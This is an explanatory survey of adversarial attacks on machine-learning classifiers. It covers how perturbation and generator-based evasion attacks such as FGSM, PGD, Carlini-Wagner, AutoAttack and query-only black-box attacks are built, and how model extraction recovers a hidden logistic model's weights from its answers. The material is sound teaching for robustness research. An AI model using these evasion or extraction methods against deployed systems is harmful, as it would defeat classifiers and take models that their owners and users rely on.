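# Discriminative and generative adversarial attacks on machine-learning models: how each is built and what each threatens

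## What do "discriminative attack" and "generative attack" mean?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make the model give wrong answers or reveal information that its owner wants to keep private. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit" for a photograph, or "spam" or "legitimate" for an e-mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces attacks on simple spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Szegedy's group and Biggio's group independently found an efficient way to attack neural networks, and Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial example". An adversarial example is an input, made by an attacker, that people label correctly but the target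 model (the model under attack) labels wrongly.

A stop sign can illustrate two ways of making an adversarial example. In the first, the attacker alters a real sign, as Eykholt and colleagues did when they used black and white stickers to make a road-sign classifier misread signs. In the second, the attacker makes a new sign. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) describes such a sign, which may have a different font and a smaller size as long as people still read it as a stop sign and the classifier does not.

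The stickers are a perturbation, or "discriminative", attack, in which the attacker changes a real input within a set limit until the target model assigns it a different label. In a generative attack, a second, trained model produces the adversarial input or the change to it, so the new sign counts as one if such a model designed it. The two categories overlap because a trained model can also design stickers.

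The stop-sign example is useful for explaining how an attack works, but it is less realistic as a crime. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) points out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can more easily cover or remove the sign.

### Classifiers, boundaries and gradients

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network usually computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The inputs that share a label form a region in the space of all possible inputs, and the decision boundary is the surface where two regions meet and their labels tie for the highest score. An attacker who starts from a correctly labelled image of a stop sign needs an image on the other side of that boundary that people would still call a stop sign.

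The model's parameters, written $\theta$ and often millions in number, determine where the boundary lies. Training sets them using a loss $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the model confidently gives input $x$ its correct label $y$ and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that may vary, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training repeatedly computes the gradient with respect to $\theta$ and moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction. An attacker who can see inside the model keeps $\theta$ fixed, computes the gradient with respect to $x$, and moves $x$ along it. If $x$ is an image, this gradient shows whether making each pixel lighter or darker will raise the loss.

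A perturbation attack also needs a limit. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker allows, and a norm is the rule for measuring it. Serban and colleagues list three norms in common use:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ between the two images.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value.

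A budget means little unless its norm is stated. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, shifting every pixel by 0.1 makes an $L_\infty$ change of 0.1 and an $L_2$ change of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white makes a change of 1 by both measures. Shifting every pixel is therefore the smaller change by $L_\infty$ but the larger one by $L_2$.

### Generators, GANs and diffusion models

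A generator is a model that turns random numbers, a label or a real input into a new input. It makes each output from a list of numbers called the latent code, written $z$. Changing the code changes the picture, so an attacker can search over codes instead of pixel values. This helps because, with a good generator, nearly every code gives a realistic picture, while random pixel values almost always give static.

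Many generators in this literature come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The word "adversarial" refers here to the method of training. A GAN consists of a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$, a second network that receives an image and puts out the probability that the image is real. The two train in competition over one quantity:

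$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images and is high when $D$ rates them as real. The second is an average over generated images and is high when $D$ rates them as fake. Training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it, until $D$ can no longer tell real images from generated ones. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) notes that early in training the generator's images are so poor that $D$ rejects them with high confidence. Goodfellow's group therefore trained $G$ to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$. Some later versions also give the generator a label $y$, so that a user can request an image of a particular class.

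A diffusion model also generates images, but by a different method. During training, a fixed procedure adds noise to real images step by step until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. To make a new image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

### Where the attacks stand in NIST's scheme

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Vassilev and colleagues supply a vocabulary for writing one. They distinguish three goals for attacks on predictive models, which include classifiers. An availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks training data or details of the model.

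NIST then lists six attacker capabilities. Four are control over the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs to the finished model, which NIST calls testing data control. The fifth is query access, which lets an attacker submit inputs and receive predictions. The sixth, "label limit", is actually a restriction, under which an attacker can plant training samples but cannot choose their labels.

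Attackers differ in how much they know about the target. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its architecture and training data. Vassilev and colleagues defend this strong assumption as a way of testing a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target and can at most send it queries and see its answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters, or hold data that resembles the training data.

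Both versions of the stop-sign attack are evasion, which this scheme classes as an integrity violation at deployment. The attacker controls only what the camera sees. Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The stickers fit the evasion category well, but the new sign is a slightly awkward fit because NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" and the sign's maker has modified nothing. Its goal and stage still make it evasion. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term this broadly to real cases, including the masks and deepfakes with which people tried to get past an identity-checking service in 2020.

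A generative attack also requires a trained generator, and training one takes data. Song and colleagues explicitly assume that their attacker can obtain a large number of images of the right kind. An attacker who has such images and can query the target would count as gray-box under NIST's definitions, even without being able to see inside the target.

Privacy attacks are a separate category from evasion, and attackers can carry out many of them with query access alone. In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs features of the training data from the model; NIST classes attacks of this sort as data reconstruction. Extraction can also help with evasion. The attacker uses the copy as a substitute model, building adversarial examples with full knowledge of its parameters and then trying them on the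 real target. This works to the extent that an example made for one model also fools another, a tendency known as transferability.

### The history of the names

Researchers used "discriminative" and "generative" to describe models before applying the terms to attacks. Vassilev and colleagues use "discriminative" for models that learn only a decision boundary, and give logistic regression, support vector machines and convolutional networks as examples. A generative model learns how the data are distributed and can produce new samples. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data* (2021) makes the same distinction within deep learning, and classifies GANs as generative and convolutional networks as discriminative.

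*Security Matters* (2018), a survey, comes closest to applying the two terms to attacks. It likens the defender, who has to classify every input correctly, to a discriminative model, and the attacker, who generates new examples, to a generative one. This comparison cannot sort attacks into two kinds, because it puts every attacker on the generative side, including the one with the stickers, and uses "discriminative" to describe the defence.

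Other surveys treat the GAN itself as a type of attack. Chakraborty and colleagues head one section "Generative Adversarial Attack(GAN)", but the section describes how a GAN trains and doesn't describe an attack. Their summary lists GANs under evasion, along with a GAN-based attack on collaborative learning, in which several parties train a model jointly. They say this second attack endangered the privacy of the collaborative system, so its goal is different from evasion, and the two are connected only by the use of a GAN. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) also includes the GAN in a list of attack methods, but explains more carefully that an adversary can use one to make adversarial examples.

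A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a way of training a generator, and it doesn't determine what the generator is used for. *Generative Models for Security* (2021) covers the use of generative models to craft adversarial examples, to defend against them and to poison training data.

Attacks *on* generative models differ from generative attacks because the generator is the target. *Adversarial examples for generative models* (2017) attacks models that compress an image into a latent code and rebuild the image from it. The attacker alters the input so that the rebuilt image shows something different. In one test on handwritten digits, the researchers altered images of a zero to try to make the model return a four. The model returned some digit other than zero in about 76% of cases and a four in none, so the attack spoiled the output without controlling it. NIST's index of attacks also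 divides them by target, with one list for predictive AI and one for generative AI. The generative AI list includes prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a chatbot processes, but does not include counterfeit stop signs.

In earlier drafts, Song and colleagues called their inputs "Generative Adversarial Examples". They switched to "Unrestricted Adversarial Examples" to distinguish their work from another. A separate group independently chose the same name at about the same time for adversarial examples beyond small perturbations. The new name is better because it describes the property that matters to a defender rather than the tool used to make the input. That property is that the input need not lie close to any existing one.

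Serban and colleagues offer the most workable division in the surveys, separating attacks that modify a real input from attacks that generate an adversarial input from noise. But their own catalogue doesn't fit this division well. They class 20 of their 22 attacks as modifying and two as generating, yet both of those two start from a real input. One, the adversarial transformation network, takes an image and returns an altered version. The other, called natural adversarial examples, converts a real input into a latent code, searches the neighbourhood of that code, and turns the result back into an image. These two differ from the other 20 because they use a trained network to produce the adversarial input, which is not clear from the label "generate".

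NIST's taxonomy and the attack classifications by Serban's and Chakraborty's groups do not contrast "discriminative attacks" with "generative attacks", which is reason enough to treat the pair as informal usage. Other catalogues, such as MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base of attacks on AI systems or the standards of ISO and ETSI, may use the terms differently. "Perturbation attack" is a better name for the first kind because it describes what the attacker does.

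### Two sets of adversarial examples

Song and colleagues give definitions that avoid the trouble with names. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let $o$ be an oracle, a function that stands in for human judgement and gives every image in $\mathcal{O}$ its true label. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal{T}$ a collection of test images drawn from $\mathcal{O}$. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then the set

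$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

In other words, $x$ is a realistic image within the budget $\epsilon$ of some test image $x'$. The classifier labels $x'$ correctly but gives $x$ a different label, even though people give both images the same one.

The unrestricted adversarial examples are the set

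$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

which contains every realistic image on which people and the classifier disagree. The test image and the budget have both gone. Since $o(x) \ne f(x)$ is also one of the conditions for membership in $\mathcal{A}_p$, every perturbation-based example is an unrestricted one, and the first set lies inside the second: $\mathcal{A}_p \subset \mathcal{A}_u$. The stickered sign is in both if the stickers stay within the budget. The newly made sign is in $\mathcal{A}_u$ and, unless it happens to resemble a stored photograph closely, outside $\mathcal{A}_p$.

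Both definitions depend on where an input lies, not on whether a generator produced it, so an attacker can leave the small set without training anything. In work summarised by Serban and colleagues, Engstrom and colleagues fooled image classifiers just by rotating and shifting pictures. A rotated picture can differ from the original at almost every pixel and still have the same meaning. $\mathcal{A}_u$ also includes ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong even when no attacker is involved, so the set is very large and a guarantee against all of it would be ambitious.

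The budget is useful because it settles the true label. If $x$ differs from a labelled stop sign by an amount that nobody can see, it is still a stop sign, and no one has to check. An image made from nothing has no original label to keep, so the researcher has to ask people what they see. The budget is less convincing as a description of real attackers. Serban and colleagues argue that in most deployments no human watches the inputs, so an attacker often has no reason to keep a change small. Earlier work on spam allowed the sender to rewrite the whole message.

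The difference also affects how researchers report results. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the target mislabels, and for synthesised inputs an attempt counts as a success only if people also confirm the intended label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. It gives no information about the part of $\mathcal{A}_u$ outside that budget.

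### Three separate differences

The labels "discriminative" and "generative" run together three questions that have independent answers.

One distinction is how the attacker finds the adversarial input. Most methods run a new search for every input. Others first train a generator, which then produces each adversarial input in a single pass. An attack can also use a generator that was not trained to attack. Song and colleagues train theirs only to make realistic images, then search its latent codes for each example that the target misclassifies. They also show that if the generator is replaced with a look-up that returns stored test image number $z$, and the search can add a little noise, then with suitable settings the procedure comes close to the standard gradient-based perturbation attacks.

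Another is how far the result lies from a real input, the subject of the two sets above. The third is how the attacker gets information about the target. Projected gradient descent, which takes repeated gradient steps while staying within the budget, requires the target's gradients. Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) estimates those gradients by querying the target with slightly different inputs and comparing the scores. The substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues uses the target's answers to train an imitation and takes the gradients from that.

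The answers combine fairly freely. An adversarial transformation network is a trained generator whose outputs stay near real inputs. Its inventors demonstrated it with full access to the target, though Serban and colleagues think black-box use is possible. Their catalogue marks natural adversarial examples as white-box, but the search they describe only queries the classifier, so it belongs with the query methods. *Practical Inference-Time Attacks* describes a generator trained to produce adversarial examples directly, including patterned eyeglass frames that attack face recognition and images that attack a handwritten-digit classifier.

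| How the attacker finds the input | Distance from a real input | Information about the target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for each input | Near | Gradients | Projected gradient descent |
| Search for each input | Near | Queries | Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) |
| Search for each input | Near | Substitute model | Substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues |
| Trained generator | Near | Gradients | Adversarial transformation network |
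| Search for each input, among latent codes | Synthesised | Gradients | Unrestricted attack of Song and colleagues |
| Search for each input, among latent codes | Synthesised, starting from a real input's code | Queries | Natural adversarial examples |
| Trained generator | Synthesised | Gradients | Digit generator in *Practical Inference-Time Attacks* |

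## How is a perturbation attack constructed?

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat a perturbation attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker raises the target's loss as far as the budget allows. With a norm as the limit, it reads

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $x$ is an input that the target labels correctly, $y$ is its true label and $\delta$ is the change. If $x$ is an image, every pixel value of $x+\delta$ must also stay between 0 and 1. The attacker works on the loss because the label gives no guidance. It stays the same until the input crosses the decision boundary, whereas the loss responds to every small change.

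This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ and lowers the loss for $t$ instead.

Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that alters the label, as Szegedy's group did in 2013. A researcher who knows the size of that change for every test image can calculate robust accuracy at any budget by counting the correctly labelled images that need a change larger than the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget instead of a single point.

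The norm determines how the attacker may change an image. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker can change every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. Small budgets produce a faint grain across the image. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common test budget is 8/255, or eight steps of brightness. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is 0.3, which is easily visible.

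An $L_2$ budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate most of them in one part of the image. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues observe in *Square Attack* (2019) that $L_2$ perturbations tend to be more localised than $L_\infty$ ones. An $L_0$ budget lets the attacker repaint a few pixels in any colour. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner changed the labels of photographs from ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, by repainting an average of 48 of the roughly 89,000 pixels in each.

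### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derive it by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the input over short distances:

$$J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \delta_i g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss for pixel $i$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ separately, anywhere from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, upwards where its slope is positive and downwards where it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

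$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

A logistic classifier shows how much one FGSM step can change a prediction. It computes a score $s = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and converts it into a probability with $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. FGSM is exact for this model because the score is linear in the input.

Suppose the classifier has 1,000 features, every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and an input has a score of +3. The classifier then gives the correct label a probability of about 0.95. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the attacker subtracts 0.1 from every feature with a positive weight and adds 0.1 to every feature with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.005, for a total of $0.1 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 5$. The score falls to −2 and the probability of the correct label to about 0.12. An $\epsilon$ just above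 0.06 would have been enough to change the label.

If each feature instead moves by 0.1 up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is $0.005 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.16$. The attacker's shift of 5 is about 32 times as large. The two perturbations are the same size by all three norms and differ only in their signs.

The attacker's shift in the score also grows in proportion to the number of features, while the $L_\infty$ size of the change stays at 0.1. With 10 features instead of 1,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues used this effect to explain adversarial examples. They argued that neural networks are too linear, because designers prefer components that behave linearly and are therefore easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. An image has thousands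 of pixels, so many imperceptible changes can add up to a large change in the output.

In experiments on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM raised the error rate of a maxout network, a neural network built from linear pieces, to 89.4%. The network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%. At the same $\epsilon$, the error rate of a logistic classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

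A later paper, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), concludes that the account's basic assumption is false. A network built from ReLU units divides the input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. If the account were literally true, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. The paper reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

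Carlini and Wagner, however, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the raw score for the target label rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true if the slope changes only a little between regions. The logistic example therefore still explains how small changes accumulate, even though real networks are not linear over the distance an attack moves the image.

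### Projected gradient descent

A single step often falls short because the slope changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner tried to make a model give MNIST images a wrong label picked at random. FGSM succeeded in 42% of cases, even with a search for the best $\epsilon$. An iterative version, which takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each, succeeded every time.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard form of this iterative attack. For an $L_\infty$ budget it works as follows:

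1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, and move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
3. If any pixel is now more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. Clip all values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times. If there is time, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

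In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ is the projection in the third step. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel can reach its limit in four steps, and the remaining steps serve to correct its direction. For an $L_2$ budget the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the total change whenever it is longer than $\epsilon$.

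The loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height. The researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better adversarial examples than PGD does, but conceded that isolated higher peaks could exist, although their restarts found none. This conjecture is also why adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, commonly uses PGD to make them.

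### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted to test defensive distillation, a defence that reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$. Its $L_2$ version solves

$$\min_\delta \ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\right)$$

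The $Z_i$ are the logits, the raw scores that a network computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. While another label has a higher logit than $t$, $h$ equals the gap between the highest logit and that of $t$. With $\kappa = 0$, $h$ stops falling once $t$ ties for the highest logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attacker continue until $t$ leads by a margin, which produces a more confident misclassification.

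The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. If it is too low, the label doesn't change, and if it is too high, the change is larger than it needs to be. Carlini and Wagner find a suitable value by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient steps each. To keep pixel values valid, they write each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w_i$, and search over $w$. They then round the pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. If rounding makes the attack fail, they adjust single pixels until it works again.

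They chose $h$ after comparing seven candidates. The worst was the cross-entropy loss, which earlier attacks had mostly used. The best candidates needed changes about a third as large. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is tiny near the original image and much larger near the adversarial one, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search.

The $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ norms do not suit gradient descent, so each needs its own procedure. For $L_0$, the attacker runs the $L_2$ attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the attack fails. For $L_\infty$, the attacker penalises only the part of each change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth whenever every change is below it.

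All three versions succeeded on every image tested. The $L_0$ and $L_2$ versions needed changes two to ten times smaller than those made by the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, flipping the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any label the attacker wanted. The $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but none took more than a few minutes per image.

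The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. That defence makes the logits much larger, raising their average total size from 5.8 to 482. Softmax then returns probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. Adversarial examples still existed, but earlier attacks could not find them without a usable gradient. Researchers call this kind of false protection gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner avoided it by working on the logits directly.

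### AutoAttack

An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, since a better attack may succeed. Calculating a model's exact robustness to norm-limited changes is usually impractical because the problem is NP-hard in general, meaning no known method solves it efficiently for every model. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) count 18 proposed defences that three follow-up papers showed to be weaker than first reported.

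PGD itself was part of the problem. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two causes, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. It halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found so far. They also propose a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

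$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by 100 scales the numerator and denominator equally, so large logits no longer make the slope vanish. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 79.67% with the cross-entropy loss and 41.16% with a targeted version of the new loss.

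AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted version of the new loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong labels.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change.
- Square Attack, which uses only the target's scores and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the combination on 49 published models that had no random component, and robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero.

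Using varied attacks matters because almost any single attack can fail badly on some model. Robust accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 percentage points higher than under the best attack. The largest gap was 70 points for Square Attack and 59 for FAB, but never more than 12 for Auto-PGD with the new loss.

AutoAttack became a standard test largely because it needs no tuning, so two groups can run it on the same model and compare results. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, adopted it, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports more than 120 defence models there. AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, recommend it as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

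### The same search without gradients

Attackers from outside a company rarely have access to its model's gradients. If the model returns a score for each label, they can estimate the gradient instead. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate, written here for the loss:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x + \mu u) - J(x)}{\mu}\, u$$

The attacker moves the input a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u$ and compares the loss before and after. The gradient estimate points along $u$ if the loss rises and in the opposite direction if it falls. Averaging over many directions improves the estimate, which the attacker can then use in PGD.

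Zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO) needs many queries because it measures the slope one pixel value at a time. According to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019), this takes two queries per value in each round, and the attack runs for hundreds to thousands of rounds. One round would take 1,568 queries for an MNIST digit and more than 536,000 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. *ZOO* (2017) acknowledges that the naive method can be impractical for large models. To save queries, its attack updates some pixel values before estimating the full gradient.

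Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It first adds vertical stripes, one pixel wide, that shift each colour value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ for each colour channel. The attacker queries the model once and keeps the square only if the correct label's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk.

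In Square Attack, the squares start large and shrink on a schedule designed for 10,000 queries, and the attack stops at the first success. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because image networks process pixels in small square patches. On ImageNet, the attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier $L_\infty$ attack of this type. It also gets past some gradient masking. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of at least 32% under each gradient-based attack but only 20% under Square Attack.

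Many deployed systems return only a label. A small change to the input then usually gives the attacker no information, because the label changes only at the decision boundary. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start their Boundary Attack with an image of random noise that the target already labels differently from the original, and gradually move it towards the original. In each round, the attacker takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, and checks the label. If the image is still adversarial, the attacker moves it slightly towards the original and checks again.

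Each round therefore takes one or two queries, but the attack needs many rounds. The attacker adjusts the step size so that about half of the sideways steps remain adversarial, which is the share expected if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale. On three ImageNet networks, the attack changed images less than the Carlini-Wagner attack with its default settings but more than DeepFool, another white-box attack. Brendel and colleagues also used it to fool two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai.

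HopSkipJump replaces the random walk with an estimated direction. *Back in Black* (2021) describes an attacker who adds noise until the label changes, then finds the boundary by binary search between the noisy image and the original. Ten queries narrow the boundary's position to about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. Small random changes are informative again at the boundary, because some restore the original label and others do not. The attacker averages these changes after reversing the sign of those that restore the original label. The average approximates the direction away from that label. The attacker then takes a step in that direction and repeats the binary search, which brings the image closer to the original.

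Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) report that *HopSkipJumpAttack* needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only attacks. *ADBA* (2024) uses even fewer queries by skipping the precise search for the boundary. It tests two directions at the same distance, and if only one changes the label, that direction is better.

Attackers can also prepare the perturbation on a substitute model, which avoids most queries to the target. The next section explains how they obtain the substitute model.

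### What the threat model assumes

All these attacks assume that the attacker starts from a real input, controls the exact values that the model receives, and changes them only slightly, because a small change is supposed to leave the meaning intact. Gilmer and colleagues found similar assumptions in well over fifty papers on defences and argued that few real attackers fit them.

Gilmer and colleagues object that real attackers often choose or create their own starting point. Spammers design images from scratch to get past filters, and malware writers can create any program that still does its job. Even an attacker who has to use randomly drawn inputs can submit them unaltered and wait for a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences against perturbations increase the error rate on ordinary inputs, which makes this attack easier.

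Gilmer and colleagues also argue that norms are a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change by any of the norms. Pictures at the same $L_2$ distance from an original can also look very different. They found no convincing real case in which the attacker needs an undetectable change. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for example, crop or re-film the picture to avoid copyright detection, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes.

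They illustrated the point on an MNIST model that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3. Other researchers had not managed to break the model within that budget. Altering only the background pixels, which left the digit readable, reduced its accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, and it took a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. Square Attack's schedule has thousands of queries, but this attack needs far fewer because the attacker no longer has to keep the change small.

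An attacker who uploads an image file can realistically control its exact pixel values. This is less realistic when the model receives its input through a camera, because a change of one bit per pixel is unlikely to survive being photographed. Attacks with stickers or eyeglasses therefore use larger, more visible patterns.

Goodfellow, a co-author of the critique, disagreed with part of it in the paper. In his view, the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. FGSM errors are dangerous by this standard, although they occupy a tiny part of the input space. He also defended research on small perturbations as basic research that may help security later. According to the critique, he and his colleagues had intended norm-limited examples as a simple problem whose solution might carry over to other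 problems, but by 2018 the best solutions had not done so.

The main reply to the critique is that a norm budget sets a clear minimum standard that anyone can test. Because changes within the budget leave the true label the same, researchers can check thousands of inputs automatically. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) grants that resisting small perturbations does not imply resisting realistic attackers, but argues that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against those attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020) likewise calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

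The reply is most convincing when a realistic attacker can also make the small changes, as someone who uploads an image file can. It is weaker when the attacker can alter a road sign but cannot set the pixel values that the car's camera records, because a model could fail the $L_\infty$ test and still classify every sign that attacker could make correctly.

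## How does an attacker learn a hidden model from its answers?

Companies often keep a model on their own servers and sell access to its answers. A customer submits an input and gets back a label, sometimes with a probability for every label. An attacker can use these answers to copy the model, which is called model extraction.

Some attackers want a copy to use as a substitute model for preparing evasions. Others want a working model without paying the owner or paying to train one. A substitute only has to resemble the target near the decision boundary, but a copy meant for use has to give good answers to whatever its users submit.

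### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an attacker can recover some models exactly. The easiest target is the logistic classifier. Anyone who knows the probability $p$ that it returns can recover the weighted sum behind it:

$$w \cdot x + b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attacker chooses $x$ and receives $p$, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and offset $b$. A model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and one offset. The attacker can therefore solve for all of them after $d+1$ queries if no equation follows from the others.

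With two features, three queries are enough:

- The input (0,0) returns 0.5. Since $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, the offset is 0.
- The input (1,0) returns 0.731. Since $\ln(0.731/0.269) \approx 1$, the first weight is 1.
- The input (0,1) returns 0.269. Since $\ln(0.269/0.731) \approx -1$, the second weight is −1.

The attacker can now work out the model's answer to any other input without querying it. For (3,1), the weighted sum is 2 and the probability is 0.881. The attacker also knows that the decision boundary is the line where the two features are equal.

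Tramèr and colleagues extracted logistic models of this kind with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices at the time, an extraction would have cost less than ten cents. The cost does not depend on the amount of training data, so a customer could have a service train a model on a huge dataset and then copy it for the price of a few queries.

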